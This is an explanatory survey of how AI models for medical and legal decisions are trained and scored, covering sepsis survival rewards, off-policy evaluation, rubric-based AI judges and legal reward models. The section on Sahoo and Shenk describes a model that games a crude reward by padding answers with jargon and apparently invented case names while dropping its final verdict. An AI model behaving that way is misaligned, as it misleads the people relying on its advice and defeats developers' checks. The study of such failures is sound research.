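There is less evidence on whether models can help people work out what they want. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, published in October 2026, concludes that current evidence doesn't support a general claim that AI improves shared decisions. *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, a feasibility study from the same month, suggests that a model can help patients with this form of childhood arthritis think about their preferences before they see a doctor. But agreement on the model's treatment recommendations was low, and the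 rheumatologists who assessed its output didn't always agree with each other. The study calls for better ways to distinguish a model's errors from acceptable differences in treatment, which would require knowing what each patient wanted.

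## Training on patient outcomes, court decisions and experts' recorded choices

Hospitals and courts keep records of millions of decisions, and hospital records often show whether the patient lived. Some developers have trained programs on hospital records by rewarding the programs when patients survived. Others reward a program for making the same choice as a doctor or a court. A program rewarded for survival could in principle learn to treat patients better than doctors do, but it is hard to find out whether it has.

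### Survival as the reward

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. In septic shock, its most severe form, more than 40% of patients die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Doctors treat it with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but still debate the right balance between the two.

In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a program that learned from intensive care records how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor to give patients with sepsis. It sorted patients into 750 states by their measurements and estimated from the records how patients in each state tended to change after each combination of doses. It then worked out which doses most often led to survival, making a new choice every four hours.

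The reward was survival at 90 days. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) defend this choice in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* on the grounds that survival is what matters to patients. A reward for better blood pressure would arrive sooner, but they cite trials in which improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels reduced long-term survival. The CAST trial showed the same danger, as its drugs corrected irregular heartbeats but increased deaths.

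The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* reports, in a review of similar work, that patients whose actual doses were closest to the AI Clinician's recommendations survived most often. Their higher survival could again reflect confounding by indication rather than better dosing, if doctors gave unusual doses to patients who were already doing badly.

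### Estimating a policy that nobody has followed

Researchers first use old records to estimate how patients would have fared under the program's recommendations, which they call off-policy evaluation. It would be wrong to test the program directly, by treating patients as it recommends and counting the survivors, without some evidence that the recommendations are safe.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), who included Komorowski, explain why it is so difficult for sepsis in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. They built a similar system from the records of 19,275 patients, with five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, making 25 possible treatments. The reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died, with nothing in between.

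A common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the program recommends. Each patient's weight is

w = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_doctors(aₜ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is the treatment the patient received at step t, and sₜ is the patient's state at that step. The top of the fraction is the probability that the program would choose this treatment in this state, and the bottom is the probability that doctors would. The ∏ means we multiply the fractions for all the steps. To estimate the value of the new policy, we multiply each patient's reward by their weight and average the results over all patients.

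If the program always recommends a single treatment, the numerator is 1 when the doctor gave that treatment and 0 otherwise, so one mismatch reduces the patient's weight to zero. Patients averaged about 13 decisions each. If doctors chose the recommended treatment half the time, independently at each step, one patient in 8,192 would match throughout, or two or three of the 19,275. If they chose it 80% of the time, about 1,060 would match, but then the program's recommendations would hardly differ from the doctors' choices.

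More sophisticated estimators make better use of the records, but Gottesman and colleagues found all of them unreliable for sepsis. Some gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. Another approach, which predicts results from a model of how patients change, gave about 70. We can check how plausible that is. Each four-hour step before the final reward reduced its value by 5%, and 21% of patients died, so the doctors' own policy was worth roughly

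0.95¹³ × (79 − 21) ≈ 30

If every patient had survived, the value would have been only about 51. To reach 70, the program would also have had to get them out of intensive care much sooner.

The researchers compared the program's treatment policy with the doctors' policy, random treatment and no treatment. The estimates for the four policies had similar medians, and most had wide ranges. With one estimator, it looked as if the program might be better than the doctors, but this advantage disappeared with another.

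A policy of never treating anyone can score well on past records because doctors rarely leave very sick patients untreated. Suppose doctors treat all 300 critical patients but only half of 700 mild ones, and 5% of the untreated patients die. The only records that match the policy come from mild patients, so an estimate based on those records gives it a death rate of 5%. That estimate contains no information about what would happen to the 300 critical patients if they were untreated. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) avoids off-policy evaluation for sepsis partly for this reason.

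The same gap can distort what the program learns during training. Gottesman and colleagues found that their system tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Many of these patients had died despite aggressive treatment, and there were almost no records of what happened without it, so minimal treatment looked better. The recommendations were also unstable. When the researchers grouped the patients into 100 states and repeated the grouping from a different random start, the two versions recommended the same treatment only 26% of the time.

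Komorowski and colleagues faced a similar criticism when other researchers reported that a policy of giving no drugs often scored higher than the doctors' policy. They replied that this estimate used only the healthiest patients, and that the AI Clinician couldn't have had the same problem because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. They had also restricted it to treatments that doctors chose fairly often. These are reasonable defences of the program, but not of the method used to score it. If that method can rank an obviously dangerous policy above the doctors' policy, a high score is weak evidence for any other policy. Komorowski and colleagues describe the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that was nowhere near ready to direct treatment.

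### Newer rewards for the same records

More recent rewards respond to the long wait between a decision and its result. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, score each step by the change in the patient's condition, less a cost for the treatment:

R = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) − λC(a)

Φ is a health score that rises as the patient's measurements approach healthy values, s and s′ are the patient's states before and after the step, and γ slightly discounts the later state's score. C is the cost of treatment a, and λ is the weight on that cost. Older measurements count for less than recent ones. A language model selects the measurements and writes the program that computes the score, and clinicians check the selection.

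This gives feedback within hours and discourages needlessly aggressive treatment, but it brings back the proxy that Komorowski and colleagues had tried to avoid. Xu and colleagues choose among candidate rewards partly by checking which correlate with survival and organ function in the records. This check is sensible, but a reward for suppressing extra heartbeats might well have passed it before CAST, because patients with fewer extra beats tended to live longer.

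They also disagree with Komorowski and colleagues about how long to wait before judging survival. In the survival rewards they use for comparison, they count only deaths before the patient leaves intensive care, because it isn't fair to blame a program for what happens 60 days after discharge. This makes the reward easier to connect to the treatment, but a patient who leaves intensive care alive and dies a week later counts as a success.

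Xu and colleagues report scores above those of clinicians by 77.3% for sepsis, 66.7% for ventilation and 60.3% for dialysis. These are off-policy estimates from old records, not measured improvements in survival. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, combine causes of death with indicators from treatment guidelines in their reward and propose a new off-policy method to evaluate the result. They still regard evaluation as a severe challenge for the field. A better reward can speed up learning, but it can't make up for missing records of patients treated as the program recommends.

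### Learning from an oncologist's plan

Another way to avoid waiting is to use a reference decision, the choice an expert made, as the answer to match. Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, with the records of 950 patients at the University of California, San Francisco. They used 665 for training, 143 to choose among versions of the model, and 142 for the final test.

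The model they trained, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is small by current standards. For each patient, it works as follows:

1. The model receives a one-line summary of the patient.
2. Over at most five turns, it can request facts from the record, such as the stage of the cancer, a gene mutation or a measure of kidney function. It can't ask whether the patient is suitable for a drug, because it has to judge that itself.
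3. It recommends a first treatment, usually a combination of drugs.
4. GPT-5.2, a larger language model from OpenAI, compares its work with the oncologist's documented plan and reasons, which the small model never sees.

GPT-5.2 gives three scores from 0 to 5. The first is for gathering the right information without asking too much, the second for the choice of treatment, and the third for connecting the evidence to that choice. The reward is

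r = (information + treatment + reasoning) / 15 − 0.2p − 0.4c

where p is 1 if the model made an invalid request at any point, c is 1 if it ran out of turns without recommending anything, and both are otherwise 0. Scores of 4, 3 and 4 with no penalty give 11/15, or 0.73.

Chen and colleagues instructed GPT-5.2 to give substantial credit for a treatment clinically equivalent to the one in the oncologist's recorded plan, but to deduct a little if the model being trained departed from that plan without clearly justifying the change. They excluded patients with no definite plan in their notes and patients in clinical trials. The reward is therefore clearest for patients whose oncologist reached a firm decision, and these may not be the patients for whom an oncologist would most want advice.

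### Comparing eight attempts at the same case

The model attempts each case eight times, and the training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the attempts with one another. Each attempt gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes the words in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the words in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Because all eight attempts concern the same patient, the model isn't penalised for getting a difficult case. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that patient.

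A recorded plan is much more convenient for training than a recorded outcome. GRPO needs a reward for all eight attempts, which may recommend several different treatments. The patient received only one of them, so the hospital doesn't know how the others would have turned out, but GPT-5.2 can compare every attempt with the oncologist's plan.

Adding the three scores together hides where an attempt did well or badly. An attempt that investigates the case well but chooses the wrong drugs might score 5 for information, 2 for treatment and 5 for reasoning. One that investigates poorly but chooses the right drugs might score 2, 5 and 5. Both earn 12/15, so GRPO treats them identically.

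Chen and colleagues therefore also tried a variant called GDPO, which calculates a separate advantage for each score and then adds the advantages. The table shows how this works for four invented attempts, none of which receives a penalty.

| Attempt | Information | Treatment | Reasoning | Reward | GRPO advantage | Sum of separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 5 | 0.80 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
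| B | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0.80 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 5 | 0.80 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.60 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

Attempt B gets more credit than A because it was the only one to choose the right treatment, while two attempts gathered information well. (GDPO then rescales these sums, which doesn't change their order here.) If two attempts had chosen the right treatment and only A had gathered information well, A would have got more credit by the same margin. The method scores the two kinds of success separately, but it gives more credit for whichever is rarer in the group, regardless of which is better medicine.

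### What the gains measure

Chen and colleagues tested each model three times on each of the 142 held-out patients.

| Model | Information | Treatment | Reasoning | Made a recommendation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 2.12 | 1.88 | 1.93 | 86% | 0.339 |
| Llama with GRPO | 2.75 | 3.37 | 2.69 | 96% | 0.571 |
| Llama with GDPO | 2.95 | 3.45 | 2.79 | 99% | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.98 | 2.70 | 3.02 | 83% | 0.512 |

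After training, the GDPO model's reward was 79.6% higher than before and 18.8% higher than GPT-5.2's. The reward was the study's own measure, and GPT-5.2 was the judge in both training and testing. An 18.8% higher reward doesn't mean that patients would do 18.8% better or that the model was right 18.8% more often.

Much of the GDPO model's lead over GPT-5.2 comes from finishing within the five-turn limit. GPT-5.2 requested about 38 facts per patient, compared with 11 for the GDPO model, and failed to make a recommendation in time in 17% of its attempts. The penalty for this accounts for 0.063 of the 0.096 difference in reward. Without it, the GDPO model would score 0.613 and GPT-5.2 would score 0.580, a lead of about 6%. Unfinished attempts may also explain part of that remaining lead, because GPT-5.2, which also served as the judge, was instructed to give a treatment score of 0 when there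 was no recommendation. The penalty is fair, since an adviser who never reaches a recommendation isn't much use, but a general model might do better with a few more turns.

The improvement over the untrained model is more convincing, because all three scores rose and the treatment score nearly doubled. But the evidence comes from a single training run for each method.

Four oncologists also worked through 34 of the test cases under the same rules. Their average reward was 0.573, and the GDPO model's on the same cases was 0.600. For choice of treatment alone, the oncologists scored 2.91 and the model 3.38. The score measures agreement with the original oncologist, so the model's higher score doesn't show that it chose better treatments. The model was trained on 665 plans from one university's records and may have learned the habits of the doctors there. The other oncologists may have made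 equally good choices that didn't match, or they may have worked less well through an unfamiliar computer interface. With only 34 cases, the difference could also be chance.

The simulated consultation, which Chen and colleagues call the environment, cannot test any of these explanations. No time passes in it, the patient's condition never changes, and it produces no outcomes for treatments the patient didn't receive. If the model recommends a different drug from the one the patient received, the score measures how far the recommendation departed from the plan, but not whether the patient would have lived longer.

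Developers also cannot fill this gap just by having another model generate the missing cases. In *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes changes to a patient's case, such as a missing scan or a different explanation for an abnormal blood test, and a second model checks the changes against medical references for plausibility. This can help a model predict whether a patient died in hospital, which the record can confirm. But nobody observed the altered cases, so even a plausible account of what another treatment would have done is still a guess.

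### Agreeing with a court

Legal researchers can use a court's ruling as the reference decision. It has more authority than an oncologist's plan because it settles the case, at least until an appeal, so a model that predicts the ruling correctly has predicted the real result.

In *LegalEvolver*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) train a model to read the facts of a criminal case and predict which articles of law apply, the charge and the prison term. The model can search statutes, earlier cases, judicial interpretations and sentencing guidelines before it answers. Training rewards the model for agreeing with the court, and gives further credit for correctly formatted answers and well-designed searches. In one example, a defendant borrows someone's phone and runs off with it. Whether this is fraud or theft depends on what the victim intended when handing over the phone, so a search for the definition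 of fraud doesn't address the deciding question.

A lawyer who can predict courts well has a considerable advantage, but her client needs more than the most likely ruling. Suppose, with invented figures, that a court has a 55% chance of convicting the defendant of theft, with a sentence of 12 months, and a 45% chance of convicting him of fraud, with a sentence of 36 months. A model rewarded only for matching the court does best by always answering "theft, 12 months". Now the prosecutor offers 18 months in return for a guilty plea. Compared with 12 months, this looks like a bad deal, but the average sentence at trial would be

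0.55 × 12 + 0.45 × 36 = 22.8 months

The defendant might well want to accept. Developers could improve the reward by asking for well-calibrated probabilities, but the defendant would still have to decide how much he feared the longer sentence.

The model also starts from a finished description of the facts. A defence lawyer may first have to find out what the victim said, decide which witnesses to call, and advise the client whether to testify. Her advice can change the facts the judge hears, and therefore the ruling. A model trained on civil judgments could help estimate what our client with the $80,000 offer might win in court, but not what the insurer would pay to avoid a trial, or whether she can afford to wait.

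### Rewarding the answer or the steps

Another weakness of rewarding a model for matching the final decision is that it may reach the right answer by a bad route. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) studied this problem with simulated patients. Because they wrote the simulation, they knew each patient's true condition and could calculate the ideal sequence of questions, which is impossible with real patients.

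In one task, the model had to decide what to do about chest or abdominal pain. It earned a score for its final action and lost 0.03 for each question. GRPO training with this reward raised the average score from 0.251 to 0.285, but the average number of questions per patient fell from 2.5 to 1.8, further below the ideal of about 3.9. For one patient with dangerous abdominal pain, the ideal procedure was to check four findings and then start emergency treatment. In six of its 12 attempts, the trained model instead asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital.

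Asking less was an easy way to save points. Most patients weren't emergencies, so a moderate response after one question usually scored well enough.

Murphy and Saenz then added credit for useful questions:

training reward = score for the final action − 0.03n + λ × uncertainty removed

Here n is the number of questions and λ sets the value of information. The simulation calculated how much each answer narrowed down the patient's likely condition, so a repeated question received no credit. The researchers used this credit only in training and tested every model with the original reward. The average score rose to 0.313. The share of moderately ill patients for whom at least one of 12 attempts was close to ideal rose from 38% to 67%. The model still asked an average of only 2.1 questions. The test included only two high-risk patients, far too few to show whether the model had become safer in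 emergencies.

The size of the credit matters too. In a second task, on dosing blood thinners, the ideal was about 2.8 questions. The model asked 1.2 with λ at 0.03, 2.7 with λ at 0.1 and 4.1 with λ at 0.2. The middle setting came closest to the ideal, but its average score was slightly lower than with no credit. A developer working with real patients would have to choose λ without knowing the ideal.

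Yang and colleagues also argue for rewarding individual steps in legal tasks. If the model predicts the wrong prison term, the final answer doesn't show which search caused the error. They therefore compare successful and failed attempts at the same case and reward the kinds of search that distinguish the successful ones. Chen and colleagues include a score for gathering information in their reward, but every word in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a useless question gets credit for the good ones around it.

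On this evidence, rewards for steps are worth using when someone can identify a good step. The simulation could calculate exactly which steps were good. For the colon cancer patients, GPT-5.2 judged the steps from the oncologist's notes, so any errors in the notes or in its judgment also affect the step reward.

### What a model can learn by imitation

The best argument for training on experts' choices is that experts know more than they write down. Chen and colleagues compare the model with what oncologists did rather than with published guidelines, because oncologists often depart from guidelines for good reasons. A doctor might choose a gentler treatment for a patient who looks frailer than the test results suggest. With enough examples, a model could learn when doctors tend to do this, even if no guideline describes it.

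But the record doesn't always include the reason for a choice. If it omits one patient's frailty, she can look identical to a fitter patient who received a different treatment, and the model can only learn which treatment is more common. Patients' preferences can be missing too. The searchable record in the colon cancer study has fields for tumour stage, blood tests and living arrangements, but none specifically for preferences. If one patient refused a drug because she feared nerve damage in her hands, the model might learn to recommend against it for similar patients who would have accepted the risk.

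Imitation also preserves mistakes that experts share, such as prescribing the drugs in CAST, and a test against other experts' choices wouldn't reveal them.

A model can sometimes outperform the people it imitates. If each oncologist makes occasional mistakes that the others don't share, a model that learns their most common choice will avoid many of them, much as a vote of several physicians does. But the reward can't show this improvement. Suppose oncologists choose the best treatment for 85% of patients. A model that always chose the best treatment would score 5 for those patients and perhaps 2 for the rest, an average of 4.55, while a model that copied every mistake would average 5. Where the mistakes follow a pattern that the model can learn, training would push the model towards repeating them.

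Rare cases create a further problem because a model may have few examples of them to imitate. Murphy and Saenz first trained a model on ideal examples with all the high-risk patients removed. It never chose emergency treatment, so training with rewards would have had no success to build on. When they kept 30% of the high-risk examples, the model chose emergency treatment in 21% of its attempts. Training with rewards then improved its average result for high-risk patients but didn't make it reliable. Before this training, at least one of 12 attempts was close to ideal for every high-risk patient. Afterwards, this was true for only 14% or 36% of them, depending on the method. The test included just 14 such patients, but developers still have good reason to check their examples for missing emergencies before training.

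## Training on rubrics, AI judges and checkable details

A developer can reward a model for matching an oncologist's plan or a court's ruling only if someone made and recorded that decision, and for many questions nobody did. A popular alternative is to write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for what a good answer should contain. An AI judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, then decides which criteria each answer meets. Grading takes seconds and doesn't require anyone to know how the patient or client fared.

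### Turning a rubric into a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small language model this way on about 20,000 medical questions. Writing that many rubrics by hand would have been expensive, so they had another model, GPT-4o, write the criteria from each question and a reference answer. It wrote an average of 7.5 criteria per question and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a mistake to avoid).

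One question concerns a 50-year-old man whose blood has become dangerously acidic. According to the reference answer, correcting this fully would take 780 mEq of sodium bicarbonate (mEq measures the amount of a dissolved substance), but he should get only about 150 mEq in the first four hours because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric gives credit for using the right formula, showing the arithmetic and explaining why the correction is partial, and it lists recommending about 150 mEq as essential. Because the rubric includes the reference answer's dose, training would teach the model the wrong dose if that dose were wrong. Experts wrote some of the reference answers, and stronger language models wrote others.

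Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of combining the criteria. In the first, the judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. An essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and a pitfall 0.9. An answer earns the pitfall's weight by avoiding the mistake. In the second method, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single mark from 1 to 10, which the training program rescales to between 0 and 1.

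A verifiable reward is a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check. Judging a criterion like "explains why only a partial correction is safe" requires interpreting the answer, so GPT-4o-mini graded 16 attempts at each question for GRPO, the training method used for the colon cancer model.

### How much the rubrics helped

Gunjal and colleagues tested the trained model on HealthBench, for which physicians wrote the criteria. The single-mark method worked best. The model trained this way scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than the same model trained with a judge that marked answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. A second experiment, which trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others, helps show where such a gain comes from.

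| What the judge used to set the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer without a rubric produced nearly two-thirds of the total gain. A rubric written without a reference answer did about as well. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpasses the reference answer alone, but the difference in their table is 0.3 points. A rubric made from a reference answer beat the reference answer alone by about 4 points, perhaps because it showed the judge which parts of the answer mattered. It also did at least as well as the physicians' rubrics, which cost far more to write.

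The weights made little difference. In another test, removing the labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that good pitfalls are hard for a model to write because this requires predicting another model's mistakes.

GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in the HealthBench tests. If the trained model had learned to write in a way that this judge overrates, that would have shown up as an improvement. Physicians wrote the test criteria, so the gain is unlikely to be purely illusory. A model trained on science rubrics also improved on multiple-choice questions, where a judge has much less to overrate. But the medical gain might be larger or smaller if physicians did the grading.

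### A rubric for the settlement letter

Suppose a developer wants to train a model to write to the client who has been offered $80,000. The rubric below is invented but uses the same weights.

| Criterion | Type | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Explains that accepting ends the claim | Essential | 1.0 |
| Gives her chance of winning, with reasons from the file | Essential | 1.0 |
| Uses that chance to compare a trial with the offer | Important | 0.7 |
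| Asks how she would cope if she got nothing | Important | 0.7 |
| Mentions that a settlement could include an apology | Optional | 0.3 |
| Avoids promising her a win | Pitfall | 0.9 |

The optimistic lawyer estimates that the client has a 60% chance of winning, which makes a trial worth $90,000 on average, and advises her to refuse the offer. The pessimistic lawyer puts the chance at 40% and the value at $50,000, and advises her to accept. Both letters give sensible reasons and meet every criterion except the one about an apology, so they receive the same reward, 4.3/4.6 or 0.93, despite giving opposite advice.

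The developer could add a criterion requiring the letter to put her chance at about 60%. The two letters would then get different scores, but only because the rubric would treat the developer's own estimate as the right answer, as the bicarbonate rubric did with the dose.

A rubric also can't give credit for facts its author didn't think of. Suppose the driver has no money of his own and his insurance pays at most $100,000. With a 60% chance of winning, refusing the offer is then worth only 0.6 × $100,000 − $30,000 = $30,000. None of the six criteria mentions the insurance limit, so a letter that omits it and advises her to refuse still scores 0.93.

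Another problem is that the scoring formula treats the criteria as independent. A letter that invents a 90% chance fails the second criterion but can still earn full credit on the third for using the invented figure correctly. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking which criteria depend on others and reducing a criterion's credit when its prerequisite fails. By default, a criterion keeps only 20% of its credit when a strong prerequisite fails. If the letter also leaves out the apology, its reward falls from 0.72 to 0.60.

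In their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the score on a set of HealthBench questions from 56.7 to 62.9, and the score on PLawBench, a legal benchmark, from 68.4 to 75.2. Removing the credit completely did worse than ignoring the dependencies, probably because judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly failed one criterion, the answer would lose its credit for every criterion that depends on it.

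### Dangerous errors with no effect on the score

Few people would notice the missing insurance limit by reading the rubric, so to measure how common such gaps are, researchers have to plant errors in answers and see whether the score falls. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with three medical benchmarks in *When Rubrics Fail*. They took answers written by OpenAI's o3 model, had another model insert one error into each, and scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. The 13 kinds of error included wrong doses, invented studies, drugs the patient shouldn't take and advice to wait when the patient needed urgent care.

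On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie. In one illustration, an answer with a hundredfold overdose scores the same as the safe original. Each benchmark's overall result is the share of pairs in which the original answer scored higher than the damaged one, counting each tie as half. A perfect rubric would get 1 and a coin toss 0.5. HealthBench got 0.599. If 60% of the pairs were tied, for example, the original would have won in about 30% and the damaged answer in about 10%. HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question compared with HealthBench's 11, did little better than a coin toss.

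The planted errors were mostly serious. Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each. In 80.3% of their reviews, they thought the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care. They agreed most strongly about wrong doses and wrong thresholds (such as a wrong blood pressure target), which were among the errors the rubrics detected least well. A rubric's author may anticipate that an answer could miss an emergency, but can't list every wrong number a model might write.

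Tied scores matter more in training than in testing. When GRPO compares 16 attempts and one contains an overdose but is otherwise as good as the rest, a tied score means training does nothing to make the overdose less likely. However, a model's own errors could be easier or harder to detect than planted ones. Nobody had checked the original answers for errors either, so some of the ties may have been between two bad answers.

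The choice of judge also matters, but mainly when the rubric is vague. Farrow and colleagues had three models judge 490 pairs of true and false answers to medical questions. With a generic rubric, with criteria such as accuracy and relevance, some judges were much better than others at preferring the true answer. The gap narrowed when the rubric included the expected facts, since a judge that can't recall the right dose can still compare the answer with a dose in the rubric. When the researchers removed the fact-checking criteria, ties among the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%. On HealthBench, a tie was still the most common result when two better judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, regraded about 2,000 pairs.

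Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to add criteria that named the kinds of error they had planted. The judge then caught 90.6% of the invented studies and 61.8% of the wrong treatments, but it also labeled real studies as invented, especially those published after its training ended. In practice, a developer wouldn't know which kinds of error to list.

The second remedy split each answer into claims and searched for evidence on each. In 380 pairs of answers with tied rubric scores, it caught about 78% of the planted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Although some of those flags may have been correct, using this check as a reward would risk penalising many sound answers.

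### A reward for legal writing

Lawyers have used rubrics to train models too. Scale AI, the company where Gunjal and colleagues did their research, describes a small trial in which a model read about a legal dispute and wrote an analysis. In one case, a company that counted stock for shops argued that it was selling data processing, which West Virginia didn't tax. The rubric gave credit for correctly saying that the court ruled against the company, but also for applying the right statute and explaining that customers were really paying for the counting.

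After training on 51 cases, the model scored 79.5% on the test cases, compared with 71.8% before training and 76.9% for the much larger GPT-4.1. Scale AI presents this as evidence that a small trained model can match or outperform a large general one. It reports 41 test cases, but the percentages correspond to 31, 28 and 30 correct answers out of 39, which would put the trained model one case ahead of GPT-4.1.

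Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, built a more elaborate system with the help of legal experts. It scores Chinese legal answers in three ways:

- Style measures how closely the writing resembles real court documents. A program compares features such as legal terms, emotional words, conjunctions and sentence lengths with those in a collection of judgments.
- Element measures whether the answer covers the right parties, facts, statutes and decision. An AI judge gives each of the four a score from 0 to 1 without seeing a reference answer.
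- Chain measures whether the steps of the argument are complete, correct, in order and free of repetition. A program checks this if the task prescribes the steps, and an AI judge does so otherwise.

These scores often tie, so Cai and colleagues used them to train separate reward models, which give each answer a score on a continuous scale. They collected pairs of answers to the same question in which one had the higher rubric score, and trained each reward model to minimise

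−log σ(R(better) − R(worse))

R is the reward model's score, and σ converts the difference between two scores into the probability that the first answer is better. For example, a difference of 2 gives a probability of 88%. A reward model trained this way can rank answers that the rubric scored equally, but that ranking is only an estimate based on its training pairs.

The style model picked the better answer 81.75% of the time in a test where guessing would succeed half the time. Skywork-Qwen, a general reward model with none of this training, did so 78.5% of the time. In the test of legal content, each reward model chose the best of several candidate answers from different language models. The candidates scored 49.6 on average, those chosen by the legal reward model 66.3, and those chosen by Skywork-Qwen 68.0. Both reward models were therefore useful, but the specialised one did slightly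 worse than the general one on content, the part of an answer that matters most to a client.

Cai and colleagues also report that training a language model on each reward improved its answers on the corresponding measure. Someone drafting a judgment might want all three improvements. But the client with the $80,000 offer would not benefit from a letter that reads like a Chinese court document, and a plain explanation of the risk of losing could well score lower on style than a stiff one.

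### Paying for citations, jargon and length

What happens if a developer rewards only the appearance of legal work? Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, with a deliberately crude reward:

r = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length

They measured each quantity in standard deviations above or below the untrained model's average and capped it at 3 in either direction. The reward didn't depend on whether the answer was right. The questions came from 16 yes-or-no tasks in LegalBench, such as whether a piece of evidence is hearsay, and the instructions required the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

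| Measure, on 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Answers in the required format | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, among those in the required format | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per answer | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per answer | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per answer | 107 | 193 |

The reward rose steadily during training while accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, a clear case of reward hacking, in which a model increases its reward without getting better at the task. The model had mostly stopped giving a final yes or no, and responses without one counted as incorrect, so the fall in accuracy doesn't mean that it came to believe wrong answers. When it did answer, it was right slightly more often than before, but that comparison rests on only about 35 answers. In a smaller test during the training run, it gave five answers and got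 one right.

Sahoo and Shenk describe the result as a model learning not to commit itself, and name it after Saul Goodman, the fictional television lawyer. They also give a more mundane explanation, that the length limit may have cut off the answer, which had to come last. Each response could contain at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and the average in the second half of training was 250. The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, more than would fit. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would distinguish the two explanations, but they haven't done this.

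They also offer a proof that never answering is the best policy under such a reward. The proof assumes that a model can include just as many citations and legal terms whether or not it ends with an answer. On that assumption, a long response earns the same reward with or without an answer, so the model has no reason either to answer or to be evasive. With the token limit, the model does have a reason to leave the answer out, because it takes up space that could earn more reward.

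In a test on 84 questions, a program found 12 case names in the trained model's responses, and all 12 passed a check of their form. One of them, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times. Another, *Bowers v. Hardy*, resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. The program shortened some names when it extracted them, so the only way to tell how many cases the model invented is to look each one up in a database.

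Sahoo and Shenk suggest requiring the answer first, penalising a missing answer, and counting only citations that appear in a case database. Rewarding correct answers would also help, but a short correct answer would need a bonus of more than 2 to compete. Under the original reward, a bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1, while the trained model's responses averaged about 1.0. The bonus also requires questions with known answers, such as those in LegalBench.

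The experiment shows how far an answer's usefulness can fall while every feature the developer chose to measure improves. But it used one model, one training run and one set of weights, and its reward was much cruder than a rubric written by lawyers, so it doesn't show that a system like LexReward would fail in the same way.

### Rewarding real statutes

Checking that a cited statute exists is better than counting citations, but a model rewarded only for citing real statutes could cite the same one in every answer, whether or not it applied.

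Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, warn that adding rewards of this kind can lead to reward hacking, and they include a controlled experiment on it. Their remedy is to use each one only for as long as it helps. The main reward, for matching the correct answer in court cases, stays on throughout. Six auxiliary rewards take turns alongside it. They cover things like the format of the answer, the style of the language, whether the cited statutes are authentic and whether the conclusion is consistent with them. The schedule works as follows:

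1. Training switches on one auxiliary reward and regularly tests the model on a separate set of cases.
2. If the best test score has hardly improved over the last few tests, training switches that reward off.
3. It restores the model to the version with the best score while that reward was on, which undoes any later damage.
4. It moves on to the next auxiliary reward, and finishes with the main reward alone.

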